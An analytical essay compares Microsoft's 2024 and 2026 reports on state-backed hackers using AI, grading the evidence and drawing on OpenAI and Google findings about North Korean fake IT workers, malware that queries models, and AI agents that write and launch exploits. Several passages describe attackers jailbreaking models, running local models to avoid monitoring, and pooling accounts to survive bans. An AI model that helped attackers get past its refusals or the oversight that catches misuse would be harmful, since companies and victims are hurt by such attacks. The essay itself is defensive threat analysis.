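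## What changed between the two reports, and how much of the change is real?

Microsoft described far more uses of AI in March 2026 than in February 2024, partly because attackers were doing more with it. But Microsoft had also looked at other groups and written a different kind of report, so its findings would have differed even if attackers had not changed how they used AI.

To separate these effects, it helps to look at what supports each claim in the newer report. The table below uses four grades:

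- **Trace:** Microsoft names a group and shows or describes something the group left behind, such as a piece of code or a doctored photo.
- **Named:** Microsoft names a group but gives readers nothing to examine.
- **Unattributed:** Microsoft refers only to "threat actors".
- **Others:** Microsoft relies on what other people have published.

The grades cover only what Microsoft made public. Its analysts may well have better evidence than they released.

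| Stage or use | February 2024 | March 2026 | Evidence for the 2026 finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on known security flaws | Emerald Sleet asked about Follina and other flaws | Models explain reported flaws and how someone might exploit them | Named, but the example dates from 2024 |
| Research on targets and tools | Four groups looked up subjects from radar imaging to experts on North Korea | Groups study job advertisements to shape false identities; attackers ask for advice on tools | Named for the advertisements (Jasper, Coral and Sapphire Sleet); unattributed for the tools |
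| Websites and servers | Crimson Sandstorm asked for some code for websites and remote servers | AI helps to invent web addresses and to build and repair servers | Named for fast website building (Coral Sleet); unattributed for the rest |
| Phishing | Three groups had models draft or translate messages | Models write fluent messages in many languages, fitted to each victim | Unattributed |
| Fake identities | Nothing reported | Swapped faces, changed voices, cloned voices, live video overlays | Trace for the faces (Jasper Sleet), first found in 2024; named for changed voices; unattributed for the rest |
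| Keeping a job under a false name | Nothing reported | Models help fake workers answer colleagues and do the work | Named (Jasper Sleet) |
| Malware | Crimson Sandstorm asked for help with code; a model refused a request from Salmon Typhoon | Coral Sleet generates and rewrites malware with AI, partly by jailbreaking | Trace |
| Work inside the victim's network | Charcoal Typhoon asked about advanced commands and deeper access; two other groups asked about hiding | Models explain networks, suggest routes and help to keep access | Unattributed |
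| Finding and removing data | Crimson Sandstorm asked for code to send information out by email | Models search, summarize and sort files | Unattributed |
| Extortion | Nothing reported | Models help to set ransoms, write demands and answer victims | Unattributed |
| AI agents | Nothing reported | Early experiments, mostly in preparing attacks | Named (Coral Sleet) |
| Malware that calls a model | Nothing reported | Experimental and uneven | Others |

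Only two of the twelve rows, fake identities and malware, are supported by traces of AI use. The evidence is strongest for how North Korean groups gain access and weakest for what any attacker does afterwards.

Phishing is a surprising gap in the evidence, since Microsoft had named three groups using models for it in 2024. Better evidence came in October 2026, when, according to IntelFusions, Microsoft attributed more than 100 PDF lures to the North Korean group Onyx Sleet. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, each with details specific to its target. Microsoft thought an AI platform had very likely made them. Readers can assess that reasoning, unlike a general statement that phishing has become more fluent.

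### What is new and what is not

The clearest addition in the 2026 report is synthetic faces and voices. Every request Microsoft described in 2024 was for information, text or code. The 2026 examples include identity documents that Jasper Sleet doctored. The group sometimes used slightly different versions of one generated photo for several invented people.

Keeping up a false identity for months is also new. The closest case in 2024 was Emerald Sleet, which posed as universities and non-profits when it wrote to experts, and could drop the pretence once an expert had replied. A fake employee has to answer colleagues every working day. Each request to the model may be as simple as the ones from 2024, but the worker probably makes far more of them.

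Attackers' use of AI for help with servers is only partly new, because Crimson Sandstorm had already asked for such help. In 2026, Microsoft added that a group called Coral Sleet routinely used AI to set up websites and test attacks.

Sorting stolen data for extortion appears only in the 2026 report because Microsoft's 2024 profiles were mostly of groups that gather intelligence. None of those profiles describes a group demanding a ransom. A group that wants North Korea experts' views on foreign policy, for example, doesn't need a model to estimate how much a company can pay.

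The reports also differ on refusals. In 2024, a model refused Salmon Typhoon's request for code that looked malicious. In 2026, Microsoft wrote that Coral Sleet had obtained new malware by jailbreaking a model. One refusal and one success, involving different groups and models that Microsoft did not name, are not enough to show that safeguards became weaker. Coral Sleet may have been refused many times before it succeeded.

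Microsoft's overall judgement changed less than its examples did. It described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers in 2024 and as a "force multiplier" in 2026, which sounds more impressive but means something fairly similar. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques in 2024, and in 2026 it still described what attackers do after a compromise as mostly old behaviour done faster.

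People were in control of the AI in both reports. Microsoft did not say so in 2024 and hardly needed to, because its evidence consisted of people asking a model for help. It said so several times in 2026, when it was no longer obvious that a person would be directing every step.

### Old evidence in the new report

The first example in the 2026 report's discussion of reconnaissance, Emerald Sleet's research on the Follina flaw, repeats the 2024 finding in nearly the same words. Microsoft did not date the finding or mention that it had published it before.

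At least one trade site treated the February 2024 research as recent. TechNadu's *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management* dated it to "last month", perhaps because the writer saw the month and missed the year.

Microsoft may not have had a newer example. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, DeGrippo asked whether North Korean groups were using AI for vulnerability research, and Schlomer replied, "I don't know that we've seen that specifically". She had just discussed Citrine Sleet, a North Korean group that had combined two browser flaws, so he may have thought she meant finding new flaws rather than reading about known ones. Even so, her question gave him an obvious chance to mention a newer example.

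The doctored photos also predate the 2026 report. Microsoft explained in its June 2025 post on Jasper Sleet that it had found them in October 2024, in a public online repository that also held résumés, email accounts, guides to identity theft and a sheet tracking the workers' pay. Microsoft (2024) presented its research on North Korean hackers at CYBERWARCON, a security conference, in November 2024. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the workers were using AI to add their photos to stolen documents and were experimenting with voice-changing software. The 2026 report shows two résumés with versions of one photo, which appear to be the same pair Microsoft published in June 2025.

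Unlike the Emerald Sleet example, these photos do show a change since the first report, but the change happened well before the 2026 report. Jasper Sleet was altering documents with AI by October 2024, eight months after Microsoft had described state hackers as experimenting. The 2026 report is therefore partly a collection of what Microsoft had learned over two years, so it doesn't only describe what attackers were doing in early 2026.

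Some of the material on voices and video must be more recent. In June 2025 Microsoft said it had not itself seen attackers combine AI voice and video products. In March 2026 it listed live voice changing and video overlays among behaviour it had observed, but did not say who had used the overlays or whether anyone had used both in the same call. Even in October 2026, according to IntelFusions' summary, Microsoft reported only possible use of AI-generated voice and video by Emerald Sleet.

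### Did Microsoft show AI at every stage?

The phrase "every stage" spread through news coverage. The day after the report came out, the security news site BleepingComputer ran the headline *Microsoft: Hackers abusing AI at every stage of cyberattacks* (Abrams, 2026). Microsoft itself wrote, more vaguely, that attackers were using AI "along the cyberattack lifecycle".

"Every stage" could mean that for each stage, at least one attacker uses AI, that a single group uses AI from start to finish, or that attackers in general do. Nothing in the report supports the last reading, which would be a dramatic finding.

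Even the most modest version is only roughly right. ATT&CK had 14 tactics in March 2026, and Microsoft's headings match most of them. Microsoft had no separate heading for running malicious code on a victim's machine, stealing passwords or controlling the machines an attacker has taken over. It touched on passwords and control servers under other headings, so the coverage is broad enough that I would not object to the headline on this ground alone.

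The evidence for the later stages is a bigger problem, since Microsoft named no group under its seven post-compromise headings. It described what it had "observed" when writing about Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, but it never used that word in the post-compromise discussion, where it wrote that AI "supports" or "assists" the attacker. These statements may be careful summaries of real cases, but they may also include uses that Microsoft's analysts thought likely, as the list of nine categories did in 2024.

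The evidence on the two best-documented groups doesn't fill this gap. Microsoft wrote that Jasper Sleet uses AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse its access, but its examples cover only getting and keeping the job. On the podcast, Vlad H. described AI as central to every step of Coral Sleet's work, but the published details cover only building and delivering malware and running the servers behind it. At the pump maker, those steps would take the attackers as far as the clerk's computer.

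Nor was post-compromise work a new subject in 2026. Several of the 2024 requests would fit under the later headings:

- Charcoal Typhoon's interest in deeper access resembles privilege escalation.
- Crimson Sandstorm's code for running tasks when a user signs in could serve persistence.
- The same group's code for emailing information out of a computer could serve exfiltration.
- Salmon Typhoon's interest in particular file types might belong under collection, though that is more of a stretch.

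By this count, Microsoft named groups for three or four of the seven headings in 2024, and for none in 2026. The 2024 evidence is also limited, because the attackers were asking for code and explanations that they might use later or never. In 2026 Microsoft described attackers giving models the settings, logs and files of actual victims. If that was common, it was a real advance, because the model would be helping with a particular break-in rather than only explaining how break-ins work.

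Firmer evidence came in the autumn. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described AI agents that acted for attackers inside compromised organizations. They used an openly available hacking framework called ARTEX. In EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026), a Microsoft executive cited a paid service that analyses inboxes. The article linked the service to more than 10,000 organizations. This evidence supports the broad claim reasonably well, but readers in March had to take much of it on trust.

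### Different groups, seen in different ways

All four groups that Microsoft named in its 2026 examples (Jasper, Coral, Sapphire and Emerald Sleet) are North Korean. In 2024 it profiled one Russian, one Iranian, one North Korean and two Chinese groups. Only Emerald Sleet appears in both sets of examples, and its 2026 entry reuses earlier material, so the reports don't show how any one group's use of AI changed.

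The 2026 report therefore gives no direct evidence about Russian, Chinese or Iranian groups, though they were still using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* covers a Google study from three weeks earlier that found Iranian and Chinese groups using it. Their absence from Microsoft's report is more likely due to who worked on it. Both analysts on the podcast specialize in North Korea, and a team that specialized in Russia would presumably have chosen other examples.

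Microsoft partly filled the gap in November. The summary of Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that used the ARTEX framework to "accelerate their existing workflows", including Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, identifies two others, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, as Chinese state-backed groups. None of the six was among the five from 2024, so the list still doesn't show how any of those five had developed.

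The reports also cover different kinds of attackers. In 2024 Microsoft wrote only about state-backed groups. In 2026 it included mainly criminal uses, such as writing ransom notes and cloning executives' voices, and its main examples were state-backed groups that seek money. It rarely said which uses it had seen among criminals and which among state-backed groups.

The difference in method is harder to see but may matter more. In 2024 OpenAI could look at accounts linked to known groups, so the companies had records of what people asked for. Such records include idle questions, abandoned ideas and refused requests, and they don't show whether anybody used the answers.

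Microsoft gave no comparable description of its method in 2026. Many of its examples suggest that analysts inferred the use of AI from finished products, such as malware, photos and résumés. The company also wrote that Jasper Sleet had asked AI platforms for lists of names, which suggests that Microsoft knew of actual requests. But it introduced its sample requests as ones that attackers "might use". Its information about the requests could have come from another company, from Microsoft's own AI services or from files that the workers had left publicly accessible.

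These methods give different impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose a group asks a model 200 questions, most of them aimless, and uses two of the answers in a piece of malware. An analyst with the account records would think the group was experimenting with AI, while one with only the malware would think the group builds its malware with AI. This difference may explain some of the apparent move from experiment to routine use, but Microsoft did not publish enough to estimate how much.

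Looking for signs of AI in attackers' finished work can also miss cases. Coral Sleet's malware contained check marks and chatty comments, which a tidier group could have deleted. The method is therefore more likely to catch attackers who are careless or in a hurry, which fits the analysts' description of these groups as quick and scrappy.

Account records have a different limitation, because they don't cover models that attackers run on their own computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky, another name for Emerald Sleet, was using local AI tools to avoid monitoring. Repeating the 2024 investigation today could therefore make the group appear to have stopped using AI.

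Neither report gives the number of groups using AI, the number of requests or the share of attacks that involved AI. Microsoft has published one count covering several years, in its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*. According to California Insider's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, the company identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from state adversaries in July 2025, more than four times the number in July 2024 and more than ten times that in July 2023.

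The count rose steeply, but it covers campaigns to influence public opinion rather than computer break-ins. Microsoft may also have become better at recognizing AI-generated content over those two years. I would treat the count as weak evidence that state use of AI was growing in general.

### Does Microsoft's business explain the difference?

Microsoft sells security products, and both reports promote them. The 2024 post does little more than mention Microsoft Copilot for Security, an AI assistant for defenders. The 2026 report promotes products much more heavily. Roughly a third of it is advice and technical instructions, most of which involve Microsoft products, including a new dashboard for AI risks and a service for managing companies' AI agents. A reader could fairly suspect that Microsoft made the threat sound larger in 2026 because it had more products to sell.

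Microsoft may have had the opposite incentive in 2024. It was OpenAI's partner and offered OpenAI's models to customers, so both companies benefited from the finding that state hackers had gained little from those models. If commercial interest made the first report too reassuring and the second too worrying, comparing them would exaggerate the change. I know of no evidence that this happened.

Microsoft's commercial interest is not enough reason to dismiss the 2026 findings. The report includes caveats about AI agents and malware that calls a model, which a company trying only to frighten customers would have left out or stated less plainly.

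Two Microsoft executives wrote in the opening statement of the company's October 2026 *Digital Defense Report* that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes", but they gave no figures there to support the claim. The analysts' March report is more cautious in tone, so I'd give it more weight.

Some of the evidence is also specific enough for others to check. Microsoft published pieces of Coral Sleet's code and identified the malware as OtterCookie, so researchers with a copy can look for the same features, though they may disagree about whether a model wrote the code.

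Google's reporting supports the broad picture. In November 2025 it said that groups from North Korea, Iran and China were misusing its Gemini model to enhance all stages of their operations, including the removal of data. It also described a suspected Chinese attacker that used Gemini for several stages of a single campaign. Google can see what people ask Gemini, so it has the same type of evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI used in 2024. That makes its reporting a good check on Microsoft's facts, but Google also sells AI and security products, so its agreement does little to rule out bias from incentives the industry shares.

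The commercial objection is therefore weak against the findings about Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, which include details to examine, but stronger against the unattributed lists. Google's account makes it likely that attackers use AI in the later stages, but it can't confirm the particular uses Microsoft listed or how common they are.

### Which differences come from the attackers?

The best evidence that attackers changed is Coral Sleet. Vlad H. had tracked the group for about three years and said its abilities, methods and targets had been fairly consistent for most of that time. In the six months before the podcast, or slightly less, the volume and variety of its attacks rose sharply. The group was trying things he had never seen it do, testing them on real victims and dropping whatever failed.

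This is one analyst's account and gives no figures, but he was comparing a group with its own past. The 2026 report does that only in passing, when it mentions Coral Sleet's "rapid capability growth". His team inferred that AI caused the change. New staff or more money might have had a similar effect, although the traces in the malware make AI a good candidate for at least part of it.

Jasper Sleet's workers also changed their methods. In June 2025, Microsoft noted that their résumés had become more polished and no longer had grammatical errors. By March 2026, the workers had gone from experimenting with voice-changing software to using it in interviews.

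Other differences come mainly from what Microsoft chose to cover. It had tracked the fake IT worker scheme since at least early 2020, so we can't tell much about when the scheme became important from its absence in the 2024 report and its prominence in 2026. The same applies to extortion, which criminals practised long before either report. The 2026 examples also leave out the Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups, and the report adds seven headings for post-compromise work. These are changes in coverage too, and the list of headings doesn't measure growth.

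The published evidence does not settle whether several of the differences are real. For example, attackers were probably using AI more after breaking in, since the models had improved so much, but this is hard to confirm because the 2024 report gives little detail about the groups it names and the more detailed 2026 report names none.

In March, Schlomer doubted that Jade Sleet could experiment freely, but that October Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) placed the group at the top of its scale. IntelFusions reports that in one week in June the group posed as recruiters from three fake companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Microsoft inferred the use of AI from the speed and breadth of this work. Jade Sleet may have changed very quickly, or analysts may have missed that it was already using AI in March.

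Of the original five groups, Microsoft placed only Emerald Sleet on its October scale, which covered only North Korean groups. It rated the group "expanding", the second-lowest of four stages and the lowest given to any group on the list. Emerald Sleet was among the first groups caught using a language model, but it was evidently not one of the heaviest users. Microsoft had no such scale in 2024, so it is unclear how far the group had moved. Microsoft and OpenAI could learn a good deal about the other four by repeating their original investigation, though it would miss any models the groups now run themselves.

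## How dependent on AI have attackers become?

Attackers used AI more in 2026 than in 2024, but that doesn't show how dependent on it they have become. The best guide to dependence is what they would lose without AI. Published sources contain very little about this, though they have a fair amount about how many groups use AI and for how many tasks.

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose the criminals attacking the pump maker use a model for ten jobs, from choosing the clerk to drafting the ransom demand, but could do each by hand in slightly more time. Losing the model would only inconvenience them. Another group might use AI for a single job, in malware that queries a model for its next step, and be stuck if the model stopped responding.

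### How many groups use AI, and how often?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which covers use of Google's Gemini model during 2024, comes closest to a full count of attackers using AI. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries misused Gemini, according to TechTarget. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* lists more than ten Iranian groups, twenty Chinese and nine North Korean. Iranian groups used Gemini most, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* attributes over 30% of their use to one group, APT42.

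These totals are minimums, because a group that used only ChatGPT, or a model running on its own computers, would not appear in them. A group that asked three questions also counts the same as one that used Gemini every day.

Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, reported that by September 2026 Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to "assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is probably close to the truth, but it is an assumption rather than a count. If every group uses AI, counting the groups that use it doesn't show which ones depend on it.

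The share of incidents that involve AI would be more useful, but Google's reports of November 2025 and May 2026 are collections of cases and do not include it. That figure would be hard to produce because investigators rarely see an attacker's requests to a model, and the company that runs the model rarely sees the break-in.

Google has sometimes managed to link a group's use of AI to a later attack. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a group that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly after those searches, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that AI contributed to an attack, but a handful of such cases can't show how common they are.

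Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports Google figures showing that disclosures of software flaws and the number of exploits, the programs or methods that take advantage of such flaws, nearly doubled between January and August 2026. In August, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before the software's maker has a fix, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well be part of the reason, but honest researchers also use it to find flaws, and the totals do not separate exploits that involved AI from those that didn't.

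### What did OpenAI and Google find?

Both companies can see what people ask their models, so their reports are a useful check on Microsoft's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) contains eight case studies, only one of them about hackers. Another concerns people whose methods matched the fake IT worker scheme, though OpenAI could not establish their nationality. They used ChatGPT to write résumés, invent references and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it for coding and for excuses to avoid video calls.

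That supports Microsoft's account of Jasper Sleet with direct evidence of the requests, and it came out more than a year earlier.

The table shows what each company described and what it concluded about new capabilities.

| Report | What it described | Verdict on new capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, January 2025 | About 40 groups from Iran, China and North Korea using Gemini, plus others | Attackers worked faster and at higher volume, without "disruptive change" |
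| OpenAI, February 2025 | Eight cases, one about hackers | The models gave the hackers nothing novel, or refused |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Cases from one quarter; over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, including scams and propaganda | No new tactics or novel offensive capabilities |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Five malware families with AI features; seven cases of state-linked attackers using Gemini | A new phase for malware, but mostly productivity gains in the Gemini cases |
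| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | At least seven groups using Gemini for research, phishing or code | No breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | The first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI | A shift towards "industrial-scale" use |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | AI agents that planned and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours | Its chief analyst assumed that every group's operations had benefited |
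| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026 | AI agents carrying out whole stages of attacks | Familiar methods at a new speed and scale |

Until early 2026 the two companies mostly agreed with each other and with Microsoft that attackers were using AI to do familiar work faster. Google based its November 2025 claim of a new phase on the malware, and said that most of its examples of Gemini misuse resembled its January findings about productivity. Microsoft's cautious description of AI in March 2026 therefore looks fair for its time.

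From May onwards, Google described a larger change. Its November report makes the strongest case because it includes an operation that turned newly released software patches into working attacks without a person operating it. Even then, Google thought that break-ins still worked the same way, with attackers using stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

OpenAI's verdict is harder to bring up to date. It published ten more cases in June 2025, covering deception, influence campaigns and hacking, and in October 2025 it still saw no new offensive capability. But its 2026 reports have had a different focus. The contents of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, list scams, influence campaigns and one case of "virtual targeting", but nothing labelled as a break-in. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, covered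 two clusters of accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered one campaign in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two in October.

This reflects what OpenAI chose to write about, and doesn't mean hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. The October 2025 conclusion also doesn't apply to the more capable models OpenAI released later.

### What would attackers lose without AI?

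The clearest published statement about how losing AI would affect attackers concerns APT45, the North Korean group that Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45 had sent AI thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and test sample exploits for them. Google thought that managing the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical" without AI. If so, APT45 would have fewer ways into its victims' systems without AI, but it would still have some. Google based this view on the workload, as nobody had observed APT45 trying to work without AI.

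A Chinese group that Google calls UNC795 may be the best example of heavy everyday use. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that UNC795 "relied heavily" on Gemini throughout its attacks, using it several days a week to fix code, do research and build tools. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, so much of what the group relied on was probably ordinary technical help. Google then shut down the group's accounts and other resources. In its description of the case, Google doesn't say how the group fared afterward, which would have helped show how much it depended on Gemini.

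Google called language models "essential tools" for state-backed groups in the same report. CyberScoop, covering the report, concluded that nearly all of these groups used Gemini as "one tool among many". Both descriptions can be right. Most office workers would call a search engine essential, but most could still do their jobs more slowly without one.

The Iranian group MuddyWater might be more dependent on AI. It had relied on publicly available hacking tools, but in 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it using Gemini for research while developing its own malware, which Google considered an advance for the group. Without a model, it might have to return to public tools or recruit a more skilled programmer.

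Relying on a model also exposed MuddyWater to a new risk. The group asked Gemini to fix a script that contained an encryption key and the address of one of the group's control servers. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

The automated operation in Google's November 2026 report was much more dependent on AI. The operation's system, exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. If the models became unavailable, this process would stop. The operator might manage the same work by hand for one application, but keeping up with many would be harder.

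However, Markovic notes that the system was connected to several models, including some that ran locally. The operator depended heavily on AI but perhaps very little on any one AI company, so an account ban by one company might have had little effect.

### What happened to the five groups from 2024?

In the 2024 profiles, the Russian group Forest Blizzard was asking AI for help with simple scripts. By June 2025 it was using PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that queries the Qwen model for commands. This is the clearest development among the five groups.

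The attackers were still working on the malware when Google Threat Intelligence Group published its account. Newer copies had disguised code and a different way of communicating with the attackers. This suggests they found the program worth keeping, but it doesn't show that they needed the model, since fixed commands could have done much the same job.

Google has since found suspected Russian groups using malware padded with AI-written code that does nothing. One program checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look harmless. Google did not attribute it to Forest Blizzard, so it is not evidence of what that group did next.

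A year after closing accounts used by Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, OpenAI reported banning more accounts. Some showed methods consistent with Emerald Sleet's, and others possibly belonged to Sapphire Sleet. The users wanted help with tools for guessing passwords to remote computers, with disguising malicious code and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors.

These requests look more technical than Emerald Sleet's from 2024. But OpenAI listed Emerald Sleet's and Sapphire Sleet's activity together, so the more advanced requests may have come from Sapphire Sleet. OpenAI concluded that its models either refused the requests or gave answers that offered nothing new.

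The group has kept using AI for more than two years, judging by the local AI tools that TechRadar reported in August 2026. But it probably still relies on AI less than several of its North Korean peers do, given Microsoft's low rating that October.

**Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon** are much harder to track. Google's detailed profiles from November 2025 to May 2026 cover other Iranian and Chinese groups, so they don't show what these three did with AI after 2024.

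Some of the groups in the profiles do similar work. Iran's APT42 tried to build a tool to answer plain-language questions about stolen personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where somebody had travelled. OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Chinese phishing operation whose targets included groups critical of the Communist Party, which were also of interest to Charcoal Typhoon. These cases aren't a sound basis for filling in the missing histories, because two groups that serve the same government can differ as much as Jade Sleet and Emerald Sleet do on Microsoft's scale.

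### What do account bans achieve?

Emerald Sleet's apparent return to ChatGPT is the best evidence that a ban does not always keep a group away. The return isn't certain, because OpenAI matched the accounts by their methods and described the links as potential. OpenAI found the accounts through a tip from an industry partner, so it may not have noticed them on its own.

Forest Blizzard next used Qwen, a model from another supplier, in its malware. The group may have chosen Qwen because of OpenAI's ban, or because Qwen suited the malware better.

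Some attackers use several AI suppliers before any supplier bans them. One set of likely Chinese accounts used ChatGPT to debug a surveillance tool for monitoring social media for talk of protests. The model specified in the code for the analysis was mostly a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model. OpenAI could stop the accounts from using ChatGPT for debugging, but it could not switch off the tool or see whether anyone was running it. A year later, OpenAI warned more generally that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

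Attackers have also prepared for bans. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Chinese groups using or trying out software that registers premium accounts automatically, or that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI so that the groups can keep working when one is closed. The operators of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that gets instructions from Gemini for operating the victim's phone, can send it new login keys without reinstalling it.

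Attack software built on AI agents has to send many requests, so access to a company's paid account is valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran are using* describes a black market in stolen access keys. A stolen key makes the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, who may also be charged for them.

The effort attackers put into stealing keys and managing dozens of premium accounts suggests that bans hinder them. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have been available throughout this period. If they worked just as well, attackers would have less reason to go to this trouble. Google also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers could lose the service if the companies behind those models cut it off.

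Attackers who fall back on an open model lose more on some tasks than on others. A phishing email to a Norwegian clerk would probably be no worse than one written with a stronger model, but the weaker model might not be able to find a new flaw in well-tested software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* warns that attackers do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm.

The investigation before a ban can be more useful than the ban. While fixing their code with ChatGPT, the North Korean users revealed web addresses from which victims' computers would download malware. OpenAI shared the addresses with an online scanning service, and several security companies could then reliably detect the files. Emerald Sleet or its colleagues could open new ChatGPT accounts in an afternoon, but they also had to replace the detected malware.

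OpenAI and Google are unlikely to be able to measure how a ban affects a group's output. Once the group leaves, the company can no longer see its requests, and only another AI company or a victim may know what it did next. OpenAI's total of more than 40 disrupted networks therefore measures only enforcement. To learn whether those networks slowed down, AI companies would have to compare records with each other and with firms that investigate break-ins.

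### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, another name for Jade Sleet, the North Korean group that Microsoft had just placed at the top of its scale of AI adoption. The theft was the group's largest, so it might show how much the group had come to depend on AI.

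According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, the attackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's argument is about what the attackers needed. They may still have used AI for much of the preparation, as Microsoft thought Jade Sleet had done for its fake recruiting companies in June. Jade Sleet is generally considered the same group that Google calls UNC4899. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group closed UNC4899's Gemini accounts, which the group was using to write code and research exploits. A model could easily have helped with the interviews at Binance without leaving a trace for investigators.

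But North Korean hackers were running fake recruitment schemes before ChatGPT existed, and Jade Sleet had plenty of experience stealing cryptocurrency. If Segal is right, even a group that uses AI as heavily as any in North Korea could have carried out a multibillion-dollar theft without a model of its own, though it would have had a harder time without Binance's model.

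## How far does AI replace skill in language and impersonation?

The fake IT worker scheme is also older than ChatGPT. In its June 2025 post on Jasper Sleet, Microsoft cited a US government finding that more than 300 American companies, including several in the Fortune 500, had unknowingly employed North Korean workers between 2020 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the workers must have got nearly all of those jobs without it.

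In January 2025 the US Justice Department released an indictment covering a small part of the scheme. It charged two North Koreans and three accomplices over work done between 2018 and 2024. According to Microsoft, the five brought in at least $866,255 from ten of the 64 or more companies involved, or roughly $87,000 per company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) cites FBI assessments that such operations bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neither figure separates workers' earnings before they had AI from their earnings afterwards.

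North Korea could therefore run the scheme on a large scale without AI. AI may have changed how much skill each worker needs, but the effect differs a good deal from one step to the next.

### Getting hired

A worker first needs a name, and Jasper Sleet asked AI platforms for lists of names. Microsoft's example is a request for 100 Greek names. Anyone can find such a list online in a minute, so AI speeds up this step only slightly.

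A model can suggest a plausible name, but it can't supply a real person's records for an employer to check. Microsoft found that workers often steal or rent a real person's details, including a date of birth and national identification number. In April, Microsoft (2026) still described stolen identities alongside fabricated ones.

The worker also needs a convincing background, and Anthropic found North Korean workers using its Claude model to write career histories and look up cultural references. Anthropic published simulated examples of these requests, including one asking whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science and another asking which country a name comes from. Here the model replaces local knowledge, though mostly knowledge the worker could have looked up more slowly without it.

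A good programmer who reads English could tailor a CV to a job advertisement without AI, and gains from it mainly by sending more applications. Someone who doesn't know which skills belong together gains more, because the model provides knowledge of the trade. One of Anthropic's simulated requests asks for a career summary in simple English that avoids words typical of AI. If real requests were similar, some workers had noticed that polished prose can look suspicious too.

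AI tools such as Faceswap let Jasper Sleet doctor stolen documents and move its workers' portraits into more professional settings. These tools replace skill, because the user no longer has to know how to edit photos convincingly. But hiring someone to edit photos was never expensive, and a good forgery alone doesn't get the worker through the checks. Microsoft described accomplices helping to validate the false identities through online background check services.

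AI may replace the accomplices some workers had relied on to stand in for them at interviews or sell them access to accounts. Microsoft thought in 2025 that combining AI voice and video could let workers do without this help. They would then not have to pay someone with the right accent or risk that person talking to the police.

The workers already disguise their voices, but disguising their faces on live video is less dependable. Microsoft told employers in March 2026 that a false face overlaid on video tends to break up when something passes in front of it, and that quick movements or a change of light can also expose it. Microsoft had already recommended in 2025 that employers ask candidates to hold their identity documents up to the camera, which is also a decent test for a false face.

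A candidate with a convincing voice still has to answer the questions. Workers rehearse from scripts, which include a reason why they have to work remotely. Interview preparation accounted for 10% of the Claude use that Anthropic analysed, and workers also got help from the model during coding tests. Practising with a model is training, and may make the worker better at interviews. Getting answers during a test directly replaces skill, because the model provides the skill that the employer is trying to measure.

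### Doing the job

Anthropic judged that about 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Work on the visible parts of websites and applications made up 61% of activity, other programming 26%, and work on servers 3%. These shares somewhat exaggerate the importance of coding in the scheme, because Anthropic would not see workers altering photos or voices in other programs.

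Anthropic's main finding was that the workers appeared unable to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. In its simulated examples, a user asks how to use Outlook, what a line of code containing a database address means, and what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". Competent developers often ask models for help with code, but they would be less likely to need help with Outlook.

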